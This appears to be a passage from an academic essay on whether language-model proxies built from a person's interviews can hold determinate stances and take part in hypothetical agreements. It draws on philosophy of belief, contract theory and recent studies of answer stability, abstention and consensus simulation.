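Abstention keeps unsteady answers out of the record, whatever made them unsteady, but it doesn't make the proxy steadier. An organiser could ask about a rule in 20 wordings, varying the order of options, and count a stance only if at least 16 answers agree. If the answers are independent, a proxy with a 95% acceptance rate gives a usable answer 99.7% of the time, and one with a 60% rate only 5% of the time. Maria's proxy would nearly always answer on Rule A and nearly always abstain on Rule B.

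Chan, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing*, tested a similar rule on 88 people. GPT-4o read each person's demographics and answers to three surveys, then predicted 43 further answers on a seven-point scale. It answered for the person when it gave its chosen number a probability above 75%, which happened for 51.1% of questions, and left the rest to the person. Its average error was 0.97 points on the questions it answered and 1.22 on all 43, which implies about 1.48 on those it left to the person.

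The model's confidence was therefore informative, but an error of about a point could still turn a mild yes into a neutral answer. The model may also have been confident mainly where most people agree. Ruling this out would require comparing its predictions with a guess of the average answer to each question. Chan and colleagues chose the 75% threshold because it worked well, so it might work less well elsewhere.

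Asking the proxy whether it is sure is a weaker method than counting its answers. Habermolt instructs its agents to admit when the profile gives no clear position, but other research suggests that such instructions are unreliable. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), models kept writing wrong programs even when the prompt allowed "I don't know" and penalised mistakes. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) asked models how confident they were and whether they would stand by an answer, and found that their stated confidence was more closely related to standing by the answer than to the answer being correct. More favourably, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) argues that models use an internal sense of confidence to decide whether to abstain. None of these studies tested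 proxies, for which the correct answer is whatever Maria would give.

Abstention doesn't guard against a proxy that is steadily wrong, for example because it keeps giving the model's default answer. The organiser can estimate this risk by withholding some of Maria's existing answers from the proxy and checking how often its steady answers to those questions match hers. The estimate will probably be too low for a new subject such as AI assistants.

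### Which method reduces which variation

In the table, "yes" means that a study measured a reduction or that the arithmetic implies one, and "likely" means that there is reason to expect a reduction but no direct test on proxies.

| Method | Random draw | Wording and order | Pressure and discussion | Closer to the person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Yes | Yes | No | Slightly, by removing noise |
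| Restating a position | Likely | Likely | Yes | Only if the person took that position, and still would |
| Richer profile | Likely | Likely | Unclear | Somewhat, if the material bears on the question |
| Topic interview | Likely | Likely | Unclear | Probably the most, at the cost of the person's time |
| Persona-consistency training | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, for drift from the prompt | Not shown |
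| Training against sycophancy | No | Only if the training pairs vary them | Yes, for a stated opinion in ordinary assistants | No, it spreads the existing answer |
| Abstention | Filters it out | Filters it out if the test varies them | Filters it out if the test includes them | Yes for the answers that remain, unless the proxy is steadily wrong |

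## Whether an unstable proxy has a determinate standpoint

Some of the methods for steadying a proxy only make it repeat an answer that it first gave by chance, so it is fair to ask whether there was ever a position behind the answers. A stance is determinate if there is a fact about which position the proxy, or the person, holds. A sceptic could argue from a proxy's instability as follows:

1. Only a determinate standpoint can enter an agreement.
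2. A stance is determinate only if it survives irrelevant variation.
3. The proxy's stance does not survive irrelevant variation.
4. So the proxy has no standpoint that can enter an agreement.

Even if we grant Premise 1 for now, the conclusion goes further than the premises support. Premises 2 and 3 concern a stance on one question, but the conclusion is about a whole standpoint. Maria's proxy wavers on Rule B but is fairly steady on Rule A. If wavering on one rule meant having no standpoint, hardly anyone would have one. At most, the argument excludes the proxy's stance on the individual rules it wavers on. That would still be serious, because models tend to waver most on the controversial questions that people need an agreement about.

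Premise 2 is appealing because an answer that flips when someone rewords the question doesn't seem to express a position on the rule. Moore and colleagues, for example, assume that consistency is necessary but not sufficient for having a value. But how much consistency a stance needs, and under which changes, depends on what a stance is.

### Many characters and no settled one

The sceptic's best support is *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023). It describes a model in conversation as playing a role, but more like an improviser than an actor who has studied one character in advance. At any point, many characters fit the conversation so far, and the model's probabilities are spread over all of them. Each new word rules some out. The paper calls this spread a superposition of simulacra, or simulated characters.

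Their example is the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. A model told to think of an object answers each question to fit its earlier answers, without having chosen an object, and if the guesser gives up, it names one that fits them all. If the guesser regenerates that reply, the model sometimes names a different object that fits equally well, which couldn't happen if it had chosen one at the start. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026), which turns the game into a classroom exercise, compares this to the physicist John Wheeler's "surprise" version, where the players never agree on an object and one emerges from the answers.

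Maria's interview rules out many characters, such as one whose mother was never ill. Some of the remaining characters would accept Rule B and some would reject it, and each new rendering draws from them again. On this account, the proxy has no underlying position on Rule B, so the sceptic is right about that rule. But nearly all the remaining characters agree on Rule A.

Regenerating a reply also shows whether a proxy has no settled answer or has one we don't know about. If the model had already settled on an object, running it again from the same text should produce the same object. So once an organiser has estimated the proxy's probabilities on Rule B, there is no hidden choice left to discover. The same test can't be run on Maria, because nobody can return her to the state she was in before she answered. She could have a settled view that no interview has yet revealed.

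Shanahan and colleagues focus on models before developers train them to be assistants. That training probably narrows the range of characters, but it doesn't remove the problem. GPT-5-mini, a trained assistant, still changed many of its answers when Suchecki and Florès retested it.

### A stance as a pattern in the answers

Interpretivist philosophers hold instead that someone has a belief if attributing it to her, along with other attitudes, explains and predicts what she does. In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who has to work out a stranger's beliefs and the meanings of her words together, and argued that this is possible only if the interpreter takes her to be mostly consistent and mostly right. So someone can have beliefs despite occasional inconsistency, but not if her inconsistency is pervasive.

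Daniel Dennett gave a more exact criterion in *Real Patterns* (1991). A pattern exists in some data if there is a description of the data shorter than a complete list, even if the description allows for errors. Information theory can apply this to Maria's proxy. A list of 100 accept-or-reject answers takes 100 binary digits. If the proxy accepts with probability p, the shortest possible encoding takes on average

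100 × [−p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p)]

digits, which is 29 for Rule A and 97 for Rule B. "The proxy accepts Rule A" therefore summarises the answers well, and the 5% of rejections are noise around a real pattern. "The proxy accepts Rule B" saves almost nothing. Dennett also allowed that two different sets of beliefs might fit someone's behaviour about equally well, with no deeper fact to show which is correct. "Leans towards acceptance" and "is undecided" might both fit the proxy on Rule B.

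An interpretivist can also reject the choice between a determinate stance and none. Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *In-Between Believing* (2001) that people often neither quite believe something nor quite fail to believe it. Someone who is gradually forgetting an old acquaintance's surname might remember it on one occasion and not on the next. He treats a belief as a cluster of dispositions to say, do and feel certain things, and a person can have some of them without the rest. A degree of confidence doesn't capture this, because the forgetful person isn't 60% sure of the name. Similarly, Maria's proxy may object to lying and defend a patient's wish not to know in every rendering, and vary only in its verdict on Rule B. A list of those dispositions would be more informative than "accept", "reject" or "no stance".

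It isn't obvious that such views apply to language models. Chalmers (2025), in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, uses "quasi-belief" to avoid that dispute. A system has a quasi-belief if an observer can interpret its behaviour as showing the belief, whether or not it has a mind. Chalmers thinks models are consistent enough to have many quasi-beliefs, but lack them on subjects where their answers are too inconsistent. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that everyday practice gives us some reason to attribute undemanding states such as beliefs and desires to models, though not consciousness. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for internal representations as well as dispositions to act. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, objects that interpretivism attributes mental states to artificial systems too freely.

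Over-attribution is a risk with proxies, even for someone who only wants to predict their answers. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) illustrates this with Roberta, who plays a ruthless queen in a game of Dungeons & Dragons. Her fellow player can predict her moves by attributing desires to the queen, but he can predict them just as well by attributing to Roberta a wish to play the queen. The second explanation needs fewer minds and still works when Roberta steps out of the game, so the queen has no mind of her own.

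Keeling and Street argue that the characters a model simulates are different, because the model has no coherent psychology that could explain their behaviour. But a proxy's answers may have a simpler explanation that needs no psychology. If the model accepts Rule A for nearly everyone, that tendency predicts the answers of Maria's proxy as well as her profile does. Her proxy's acceptance then reflects a real pattern in how the model answers for people in general, not one specific to her proxy. An organiser can check for this by giving the model other people's profiles and seeing whether it still accepts Rule A.

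### How well one belief explains a model's answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, put the interpretivist idea to a direct test. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Each case came with 16 prompts. Some asked how likely something was, and others asked for a decision, for example whether to take a bet. The researchers then fitted a model in which a single hidden number z between 0 and 1, the degree of belief, lies behind all 16 answers. For a yes-or-no decision j,

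logit P(yes) = α_j + β_j × logit(z)

where β_j is positive, so a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely. They estimated z from some of the answers and used it to predict the others.

For the most capable models, these predictions put the answers in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The prompts also described equivalent decisions in three ways: as a probability threshold, as penalties for two kinds of mistake, and as a bet. Weaker models often needed a stronger belief to say yes when the decision was described as a bet. The strongest models needed nearly the same strength of belief in all three cases.

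This is good evidence against premise 3 for strong models on factual questions. It is weaker evidence about Rule B, because the models answered as themselves and the questions had right answers. A model can also score well across 500 cases and still waver on the close ones. In the fitted equation, a single settled degree of belief produces wavering when it lies near the tipping point.

Alternatively, the model underlying Maria's proxy might have a steady belief that Maria is 60% likely to accept Rule B. That would be a determinate belief about Maria, but not a stance on the rule. A storyteller has many such beliefs about characters. In an example from Anthropic, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. To continue the story, a model has to represent what Linda believes without sharing her mistake.

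### Which entity would hold the stance

Two conflicting answers are inconsistent only if they come from the same source. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) compares the candidates for what a model's mental states, if any, would belong to: the model as a whole, a particular piece of hardware, the model as it runs in a single conversation, or a persona the model adopts. Chalmers favours the thread, a conversation's continuing memory, which can pass from one model to another.

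If each conversation has its own subject, 100 separate renderings on Rule B come from 100 subjects, of which about 60 accept and 40 reject. None has contradicted itself, so premise 3 is false of every one of them. But then there are 100 candidates to speak for Maria and no reason to prefer any of them. If the subject is a persona that can recur in many conversations, the renderings may all belong to one subject, which does contradict itself. Beckmann and Butlin take this possibility seriously because researchers have found directions in models' internal activity that correspond to broad dispositions. It is an open question whether a profile as specific as Maria's picks out a stable persona.

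An organiser doesn't need to decide whether the 100 renderings come from one inconsistent subject or from 100 consistent ones. In either case, Maria's agreement shouldn't depend on which conversation somebody happened to open.

### Taking the probabilities as the standpoint

On a distributional account, the proxy's position on Rule B is 60% acceptance rather than a yes or a no, and that number is as definite as any other. This account keeps all the information in the answers, and it fits the idea that a good representative of an undecided person should waver as often as she does.

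One difficulty is that the acceptance rate changes with the wording, so the account needs an average over wordings, and somebody has to decide how much each one counts. Another is that very different patterns can produce the same rate. The proxy could resemble one undecided person or a crowd of people with firm but different views.

A second experiment by Smolin and Wilder suggests how to tell these apart. They had two models reason about a case without stating a probability, kept five separate pieces of reasoning for each case, and sampled several estimates after each piece. About half of the variation in the estimates for a case depended on which piece of reasoning came first. Applied to a proxy's acceptance of a rule, the corresponding share is

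share = Var(acceptance rate across pieces of reasoning) / (p(1−p))

For Rule B, p is 0.6 and the denominator is 0.24. If every piece of reasoning leaves the acceptance rate at 60%, the share is 0 and the proxy resembles one undecided person. If 60% of the pieces lead to certain acceptance and the rest to certain rejection, the share is 1 and it resembles the crowd. If half the pieces lead to a rate of 95% and the other half to 25%, the share is about one half. An organiser who takes the 60% to mean that Maria is ambivalent is assuming a share near 0, which needs checking.

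Even an accurate 60% would be awkward to use. Maria can accept a rule, reject it or ask for more time, but it is unclear what 60% acceptance would commit her to.

### A test for determinacy

Supervaluationism is a theory of vague language that Kit Fine developed in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975). There are many acceptable places to draw the line between tall and not tall. "He is tall" is true if it is true for every acceptable line, false if it is false for every acceptable line, and neither if the result depends on which line we choose. We can test a proxy the same way, using acceptable prompts instead of acceptable lines. The proxy has a determinate position on a question if it gives the same answer under every acceptable prompt, and no determinate position if its answer depends on the prompt.

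Let V be a set of prompts that differ only in irrelevant ways, p(v) the probability that the proxy accepts the rule under prompt v, and θ a threshold above 0.5. The proxy

- determinately accepts the rule if p(v) ≥ θ for every v in V,
- determinately rejects it if p(v) ≤ 1 − θ for every v in V,
- has no determinate stance otherwise.

The threshold allows for randomness in sampling. Without it, a single stray rendering would make a stance indeterminate, and almost no stance would count as determinate at any temperature above 0.

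Suppose, as before, that the order of the options shifts the answers of Maria's proxy by 0.5 on the logit scale in either direction. Suppose also that acceptable rewordings shift them by up to 1. The last three columns of the table list the rules that the proxy determinately accepts.

| Variations in V | Acceptance of Rule A | Acceptance of Rule B | θ just over 50% | θ = 80% | θ = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
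| None | 95% | 60% | A and B | A | A |
| Order of options | 92–97% | 48–71% | A | A | A |
| Order and wording | 81–99% | 25–87% | A | A | Neither |

The proxy never determinately rejects either rule. It has a stance on Rule A under every test except the strictest, but has one on Rule B only under the most lenient. Under most reasonable tests, then, premise 3 is true of Rule B and false of Rule A.

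Requiring every wording to reach the threshold causes problems when V is large. If the shifts from rewording follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, Rule A falls below 80% acceptance under about 6% of wordings, and a sample of 20 wordings has a 71% chance of including at least one of these. More thorough testing would therefore make almost any stance look indeterminate. An organiser could instead require that at least 90% of wordings reach the threshold. At θ = 80% and with the order of options balanced, Rule A would pass, with about 94% of wordings reaching the threshold, and Rule B would fail, with about 16%. This requirement departs from strict supervaluationism, but it makes more sense for a random sample of prompts.

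Choosing V is harder than choosing θ. Suppose the proxy leans towards accepting Rule B under every phrasing except "hide bad news from a user". If the word "hide" is an irrelevant change, the proxy has no determinate stance. If the word suggests deceit and so gives Maria a reason to object, that phrasing doesn't belong in V, and the proxy passes the lenient test. But whether it gives her a reason depends on how much she minds deceit, which is part of the standpoint the organiser is trying to find. An organiser who can drop phrasings after seeing the answers could also make nearly any stance look determinate.

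Fixing the list in advance would prevent that, and other people can help draw it up. Moore and colleagues asked 546 annotators whether sets of paraphrased questions all meant the same thing. Maria would be the best judge of the phrasings of Rule B, and she could judge them without saying whether she accepts the rule.

The test can also show that a proxy accepts one rule even though it has no determinate stance on a similar one. Suppose Rule C allows an assistant to keep bad news from a user who asked not to be told, except when the illness runs in families. The renderings that accept Rule B and those that reject it for the sake of the relatives might all accept Rule C. The proxy would then determinately accept Rule C while having no determinate stance on Rule B.

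### People would fail the test too

People's answers also change for no good reason, so premise 2 might exclude them as well. Moore and colleagues asked 84 people several related questions about the same topic, such as whether euthanasia is morally acceptable and whether it should be legal. On the scale used earlier for paraphrases, which runs from 0 to about 0.46, people's average inconsistency was 0.29, compared with 0.19 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. Some of the human inconsistency is reasonable, since someone can think euthanasia is wrong but should be legal, and the scale favours models here as it did with paraphrases. Still, a standard strict enough to exclude Maria's proxy would also exclude many people on many subjects.

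A sceptic could accept this and say that people often have no determinate stance either, as Converse thought was true of many survey respondents. But if Maria wavers over a contract for a week and then signs it, she has still agreed to it.

A better reply is that a person can notice an inconsistency, settle it and be bound by the result. Suppose someone shows Maria that she accepted "keep bad news from a user" and rejected "hide bad news from a user". She might decide that silence isn't deceit when the user has asked for it. In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), Richard Moran argues that people normally find out what they believe by considering whether the thing is true, and so making up their minds, rather than by observing themselves. Davidson went further in *Thought and Talk* (1975), arguing that only a creature that understands the possibility of being mistaken can have beliefs.

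The reply in effect revises premise 2 so that a stance is determinate if it stays the same when irrelevant details change, or if its holder would resolve conflicting answers on noticing them. Maria can meet this standard even if her first answers vary. Her proxy would have to do something equivalent for its stance to be determinate.

Noticing is the easy part. Software can put two conflicting answers into one prompt, and a capable model can point out the conflict.

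Settling is harder to judge, because a proxy can always write a well-argued decision. The organiser needs to know whether it would reach the same decision again. Suppose the software shows the conflicting answers to the proxy in 100 fresh conversations. If the proxy decides for Rule B in 60 of them and against it in 40, its decision is random, just as its verdict was. If it decides for Rule B in 97, and does so whichever answer it sees first, its considered stance is determinate although its first answers weren't, and Premise 3 would be false where it matters most.

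The studies of repetition and rewording mostly tested immediate answers, so this remains largely unknown. The Korean experiments give some reason for caution, since writing speeches moved agents with different profiles towards the same side. The organiser should run the same exercise with other people's profiles to check whether a steady decision depends on Maria's profile.

A proxy can also be bound in the limited sense that its later answers follow its decision. Shanahan and colleagues mention in a footnote that a model could easily play twenty questions properly by recording an object in hidden notes at the start. Low and colleagues explain that on Habermolt, a change to an agent's memory affects its behaviour in every deliberation it joins. So Maria's proxy could write down "accept" and keep to it. Any object will do in the game, but if the proxy chose "accept" arbitrarily, its choice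 would be no evidence of Maria's position on Rule B.

People sometimes make arbitrary choices too. If Maria is torn and simply picks acceptance, her choice counts because the position is hers to settle. Others can hold her to it, and she has to live under the rule. Her proxy has no such authority, and when it picks acceptance it is guessing what she would pick. She could authorise it to use its judgement, as people authorise lawyers to settle a case. The result would then bind her because she had authorised it, whether or not the proxy had a standpoint of its own.

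Software could also find the rules on which Maria's proxy has no determinate stance and send her only those. She would then consider Rule B and leave Rule A to the proxy. If nobody can reach her, Rule B stays undecided.

### The proxy as a report about the person

The evidential account starts from the point about authority and holds that only Maria has a standpoint and that the proxy's answers are a fallible report of it. Low and colleagues take this view of the agents on Habermolt.

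On this account the sceptic is right that the proxy has no standpoint that can enter an agreement, but the proxy doesn't need one, just as a thermometer can show a fever without having one. Premises 2 and 3 then matter only because instability can make a report less informative, which it doesn't always do. Suppose an organiser has proxies of many people who have also answered Rule B directly. Here are two invented sets of results, with acceptance rates that follow a bell curve in each group.

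| | Average acceptance by proxies of people who accept Rule B | Average acceptance by proxies of people who reject it | Standard deviation in each group | What a rate of 60% shows about Maria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 70% | 50% | 20 points | Nothing, since it is equally likely either way |
| Second set | 60% | 20% | 15 points | It is 35 times as likely if she accepts the rule |

If half of all people accept the rule, the second set of results implies a 97% chance that Maria does. Her proxy's answers vary equally in both cases.

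On the evidential account, an organiser could also ask the model how likely Maria is to accept Rule B, instead of asking it to answer as her. For the best models Smolin and Wilder tested, one stated probability predicted the model's other answers more than 90% as well as all the remaining answers together did. This result measures the model's consistency with itself, so the organiser would still have to check such forecasts against real people.

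The evidential account fits proxies best, because people want the proxy's answer only for what it shows about Maria. It also separates three problems that the sceptic conflates. The proxy may have no determinate stance, Maria may have none, or Maria may have a settled view that nobody has recorded.

More renderings can show whether the proxy's stance is determinate, but not whether Maria's is. If she is undecided, the correct report is "undecided". If she settled the matter years ago and no interviewer raised it, the 60% reflects the organiser's ignorance of her view, which one more question to her could remove. If the organiser can't reach Maria, they could get some guidance by asking a sample of other people about Rule B in two wordings, pointing out any conflict in their answers, and asking again a few weeks later. If most of them settle on an answer and keep to it, Maria probably has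 a settled view too, or would soon reach one.

The account is weakest when Maria has never thought about the rule. She has no view for the proxy to report, so it has to predict the one she would reach. That view might depend on which considerations she came across first or whom she talked to. If so, there may be no fact about what she would accept until someone specifies the conditions under which she reflects, even if the proxy has perfect information about her present views.

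## What an agreement among proxies requires

A person can enter a real agreement without a determinate standpoint, contrary to the sceptic's first premise. Maria's signature binds her even if she was torn until she signed. But nobody signs a hypothetical agreement, and Ronald Dworkin argued in *The Original Position* (1973) that a hypothetical contract is not a contract and can't bind anyone as a promise does. Its force has to come from the reasons for thinking that people would accept the rule. If there is no fact about whether Maria would accept it, counting her among those who would adds nothing to those reasons.

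The premise is therefore more plausible for the agreements that proxies are supposed to make. But theories of agreement differ widely in what they require of a party, and some hardly require Maria's own view.

### Clear terms and settled minds

English and American courts generally judge whether a person has agreed by what a reasonable observer would conclude from their words and conduct, so someone who signs with private doubts is usually still bound. Courts are stricter about the terms. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981), an influential summary of American law, treats terms as certain enough if they can be used to decide whether somebody has broken the agreement and what the remedy should be. In the English case *Scammell v Ouston* (1941), the House of Lords refused to enforce an agreement to buy a van "on hire-purchase terms", because such terms came in many forms and the parties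 hadn't settled on one.

Two people can also accept the same words and mean different things. In *Raffles v Wichelhaus* (1864), a buyer agreed to take cotton arriving on the ship Peerless from Bombay. Two ships of that name left Bombay, one in October and one in December. The buyer said he had meant the October ship, the seller sent the cotton on the December ship, and the court sided with the buyer. Lawyers now cite the case for the rule that there is no contract if the parties attach materially different meanings to a term and neither has reason to know what the other means.

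Proxies could also read Rule B differently. One might take "keep bad medical news from a user" to mean staying silent, and another might take it to include lying if the user asks. If both accept the sentence, they have accepted different rules. A proxy that accepts "withhold" and rejects "hide" may be reacting to an unclear rule, even if it would have a steady stance on a clearer one. The organiser can check by asking about specific cases, such as a user who once said she didn't want bad news and now asks whether her scan was clear. If a proxy's answers about the cases are steady but its verdict on the rule is not, the rule probably needs redrafting.

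### What three theories need from Maria

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract*, contractarians consider a rule justified because everyone would agree to it given their own reasoning. Theorists disagree about what counts as a person's reasons, but most follow Thomas Hobbes and start from what the individual actually wants.

David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) is the leading modern example. It presents morality as a set of constraints that self-interested people would rationally agree to. The parties to the agreement know who they are and what they want, but only their considered preferences count. A preference is considered if what the person says matches what she chooses and the preference is stable under experience and reflection. A blog summary of the relevant chapter, Crawl Across the Ocean's *19. Morals By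 Agreement* (2009), gives three examples that fall short of this standard: someone drinks wine without knowing it is poisoned, chooses a poor wine because he has never tasted a better match for his dinner, or agrees to a proposal and instantly regrets it. A proxy's first answer on Rule B could easily be like the third example.

Gauthier also needs to know how strongly people prefer one outcome to another. His parties each claim the outcome they like best and then make concessions. As Baier (1988), in *Rationality, Value, and Preference*, explains, the size of a concession is relative to what the person could lose by conceding everything:

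relative concession = (gain claimed − gain received) / gain claimed

where gains are measured from the situation without an agreement. The parties choose the outcome whose largest relative concession is smallest. In this invented example, Maria bargains with her neighbour over Rule B, Rule C (the version with an exception for illnesses that run in families) and a new Rule D, which lets an assistant hold back bad news for one day only.

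| | Maria's gain | Neighbour's gain | Maria's concession | Neighbour's concession | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule B | 10 | 1 | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| Rule C | 6 | 5 | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| Rule D | 2.5 | 10 | 75% | 0% | 75% |

The proxies settle on Rule C. If another version of Maria's proxy puts her gain from Rule D at 5.5, her concession under Rule D falls to 45% and they settle on Rule D instead. Both versions rank the three rules in the same order, so a test of whether the ranking is stable would not have detected the problem.

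Gauthier's theory is therefore the most vulnerable to unstable proxies. Baier's objection to the original theory also applies to attempts to meet his conditions by making the proxy more consistent. Gauthier seems to require only that a person's words and choices agree, and someone can make them agree by changing the wrong one. A proxy told in its prompt that Maria accepts Rule B will argue and vote for the rule, whether or not she does. Baier also points out that Gauthier doesn't regard every choice based on an insufficiently considered preference as irrational, so it isn't entirely clear how much consideration the theory requires.

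At the other extreme, the parties in John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) choose principles from behind a veil of ignorance. They don't know their own place in society, their talents or their idea of a good life. Since nothing distinguishes them, the same arguments convince them all, and Rawls says we can view the choice from the standpoint of one person selected at random. Ten proxies built from ten interviews would add only information that the parties aren't allowed to use, so it hardly matters whether Maria's proxy wavers on Rule B.

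But proxies could still cause problems for a Rawlsian. The parties know general facts about people, and an organiser might use thousands of proxies to estimate such facts, for example how many patients would rather not hear a prognosis. Averaging would remove most of the errors peculiar to Maria's proxy, but not a shift that the question's wording causes in all of them. Rawls also tests principles against people's considered judgments about particular cases, so the proxies' instability would matter again if they supplied those judgments.

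A third approach comes from T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), which holds that an act is right if we can justify it to others on grounds they could not reasonably reject. Scanlon judges this by generic reasons, which people have because of their situation, rather than by each individual's tastes and aims. However Maria's proxy votes, anyone with a hereditary illness in the family has a reason to want relatives informed, and anyone facing a painful prognosis has a reason to want some control over when she hears it.

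Proxies might help to find such reasons, and their variability could even be useful here. An objection that occurs in only 3% of renderings has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100 of them (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰), and once it appears it deserves an answer, however rare it is. For Scanlon's theory, the serious failure is an objection that no proxy ever raises because the model doesn't connect it with anyone's situation, which could happen even with perfectly steady proxies. Somebody also still has to weigh the objections against each other, because even a complete list doesn't show which ones are reasonable grounds for rejection.

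### Reaching the same outcome as the person

The criterion of Jarrett and colleagues, which compares the outcomes a group reaches with the proxy and with the person, doesn't mention standpoints at all. Write τ for the decision procedure, ω for its outcome and Q for a way of valuing outcomes. The representative's error is

max over τ and Q of L( E[Q(ω) | person, τ], E[Q(ω) | proxy, τ] )

where E is an average over random variation and L measures the distance between the two averages.

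Under this criterion, the harm from an unstable proxy depends on the procedure. Suppose Maria would always accept Rule B and her proxy accepts it 60% of the time. If the rule must be accepted unanimously and nine other people are certain to accept it, the rule passes every time with Maria and 60% of the time with her proxy, an error of 40 percentage points. If eleven people decide by majority and the other ten are each as likely to accept as to reject, Maria's vote decides the result 24.6% of the time, so the error is about 10 points. If the other ten are certain to accept, the error is zero because the rule passes however Maria or her proxy votes.

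The last case shows a weakness in the criterion. When Maria can't affect the outcome, any proxy satisfies the criterion equally well. Taking the worst case over many procedures helps only if she can affect the outcome in some of them.

Jarrett and colleagues' experiment used records of 1,662 online group discussions with 2,290 participants in the United Kingdom. Groups of three to five people considered questions such as whether to adopt a universal basic income. Each person wrote an opinion, and a language model acting as mediator drafted a consensus statement. Each person then criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. The researchers trained models of 1 billion and 30 billion parameters to write the critiques, and tested them on people and questions that weren't in the training data.

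When trained proxies replaced one participant's critique or everyone's, those participants' predicted agreement with the final statement fell little or not at all, whereas untrained proxies lowered it significantly. The most useful extra material was what the person had written about other questions. Proxies given only demographic facts or only agreement scores did much worse. One participant had worried that a severe wealth tax would drive rich people abroad. The large trained model's reply included this worry, while the small one's reply was that the draft captured the nuances of the issue well.

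But the proxies had an easier task than Maria's proxy has with Rule B. Each one received the person's own opinion on the question, so it didn't have to infer a stance. The participants also never judged the proxies' critiques or the resulting statements. Instead, the researchers measured the probability each proxy assigned to the person's actual critique, and used other language models to rate the critiques and the final statements. Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge that human endorsement is the firmest test of representation. They say they built the proxies for simulations and do not propose them as substitutes for accountable people.

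The experiment also shows how a procedure can hide a bad proxy. When only one critique was replaced, a judge model rated the outcomes from all the proxies about equally, and even the weakest untrained proxy was only 13% below the ceiling. That gap grew to 30% when every critique was replaced, probably because the mediator tends to disregard outlying critiques. This tendency protects the group from one faulty proxy, but if Maria is the outlier, her proxy could leave out her objection without affecting the result, because the mediator might well have ignored it from her too.

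### Approximating an agreement

In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2026), Levine, Franklin and colleagues, including several of the researchers behind the psychology of moral bargaining, propose a way to use imagined agreements in AI systems. Their ideal is the agreement that rational people would reach with perfect information and unlimited time. Since nobody can compute that, they argue that a system should choose among easier approximations, putting in more effort where accuracy matters more. They use "contractualism" broadly enough to include Gauthier as well as Scanlon.

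The approximations differ in how the bargaining happens and what it covers. Real people can bargain, the system can simulate the bargaining, or it can skip this step and reuse the result of an earlier bargain. The bargain can cover a single case, the weight that each person's welfare should get in later decisions, or a general rule.

Proxies would be used in the simulations that Levine and colleagues call virtual bargaining. In its fullest form, this method models every bargainer, with that person's own values and interests, and simulates a negotiation among them. Less demanding forms fill in missing information with reasonable assumptions, which for Maria's proxy could simply be the model's defaults. If the system then stores the result as a rule for future use, a single version of her proxy that happened to misrepresent her could affect decisions long after the simulation ended.

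To compare the methods, Levine and colleagues suggest multiplying everyone's gains together, a measure of mutual benefit from John Nash's theory of bargaining, and subtracting the cost of the method. The system chooses the method m with the highest expected value of

(Δu₁ × Δu₂ × … × Δu_N) − C(m)

where Δu_i is person i's gain and C(m) is the cost. With the gains in the earlier table, the product is 10 for Rule B, 30 for Rule C and 25 for Rule D. It rises to 55 for Rule D if Maria's gain from that rule is 5.5, so this method would switch rules as Gauthier's did. It also gives every proxy a veto, since one gain of zero makes the whole product zero.

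The formula can also show anyone using uncertain proxies when to ask the person instead. Suppose comparisons with real people suggest a 60% chance that Maria's gain from Rule D is 2.5 and a 40% chance that it is 5.5. If the organiser doesn't ask her, the best choice is Rule D, with an expected product of 37. The expected product rises to 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 55 = 40 if the organiser asks first and then picks the better rule. Asking is worthwhile if the time and effort it takes are worth less than 3 on the same scale, although somebody has to decide how to convert an hour of Maria's time into that scale.

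Levine and colleagues tested whether prompts could steer four models between reasoning that takes little computation and reasoning that takes more. In the main set of 240 cases, an AI agent had to decide whether to break a rule, for example by opening the protected file of a colleague it couldn't contact. Models told to simulate a negotiation got nearly all the cases right but wrote the most text. Models told to follow rules did well on easy cases and poorly on hard ones. Models told to choose between the two methods had results in between.

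The researchers wrote both the cases and the correct answers. In the hard cases, breaking the rule also benefited the person the rule normally protects, so a model could simulate the bargain from ordinary knowledge of what people want. The result supports using generic reasons more than using proxies of individuals. Gabriel and Franklin's *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?* proposes a version centred on impartial deliberation, which would probably depend less on anyone's exact preferences.

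### How a phrase can produce unanimity

Many procedures treat unanimous acceptance as especially strong evidence for a rule. If each of ten proxies accepts Rule A in 95% of renderings, and their variations are independent, the chance that all ten accept is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If the wording instead causes all the variation and affects every proxy the same way, all ten accept under 95% of wordings and all ten reject under the other 5%. The difference is much larger for less popular rules.

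| Acceptance rate of each proxy | All ten accept, independent variation | All ten accept, wording moves them together |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 95% |
| 80% | 11% | 80% |
| 60% | 0.6% | 60% |

Each proxy has the same acceptance rate in both cases, so the organiser can tell the two cases apart only by testing all ten proxies on the same set of wordings.

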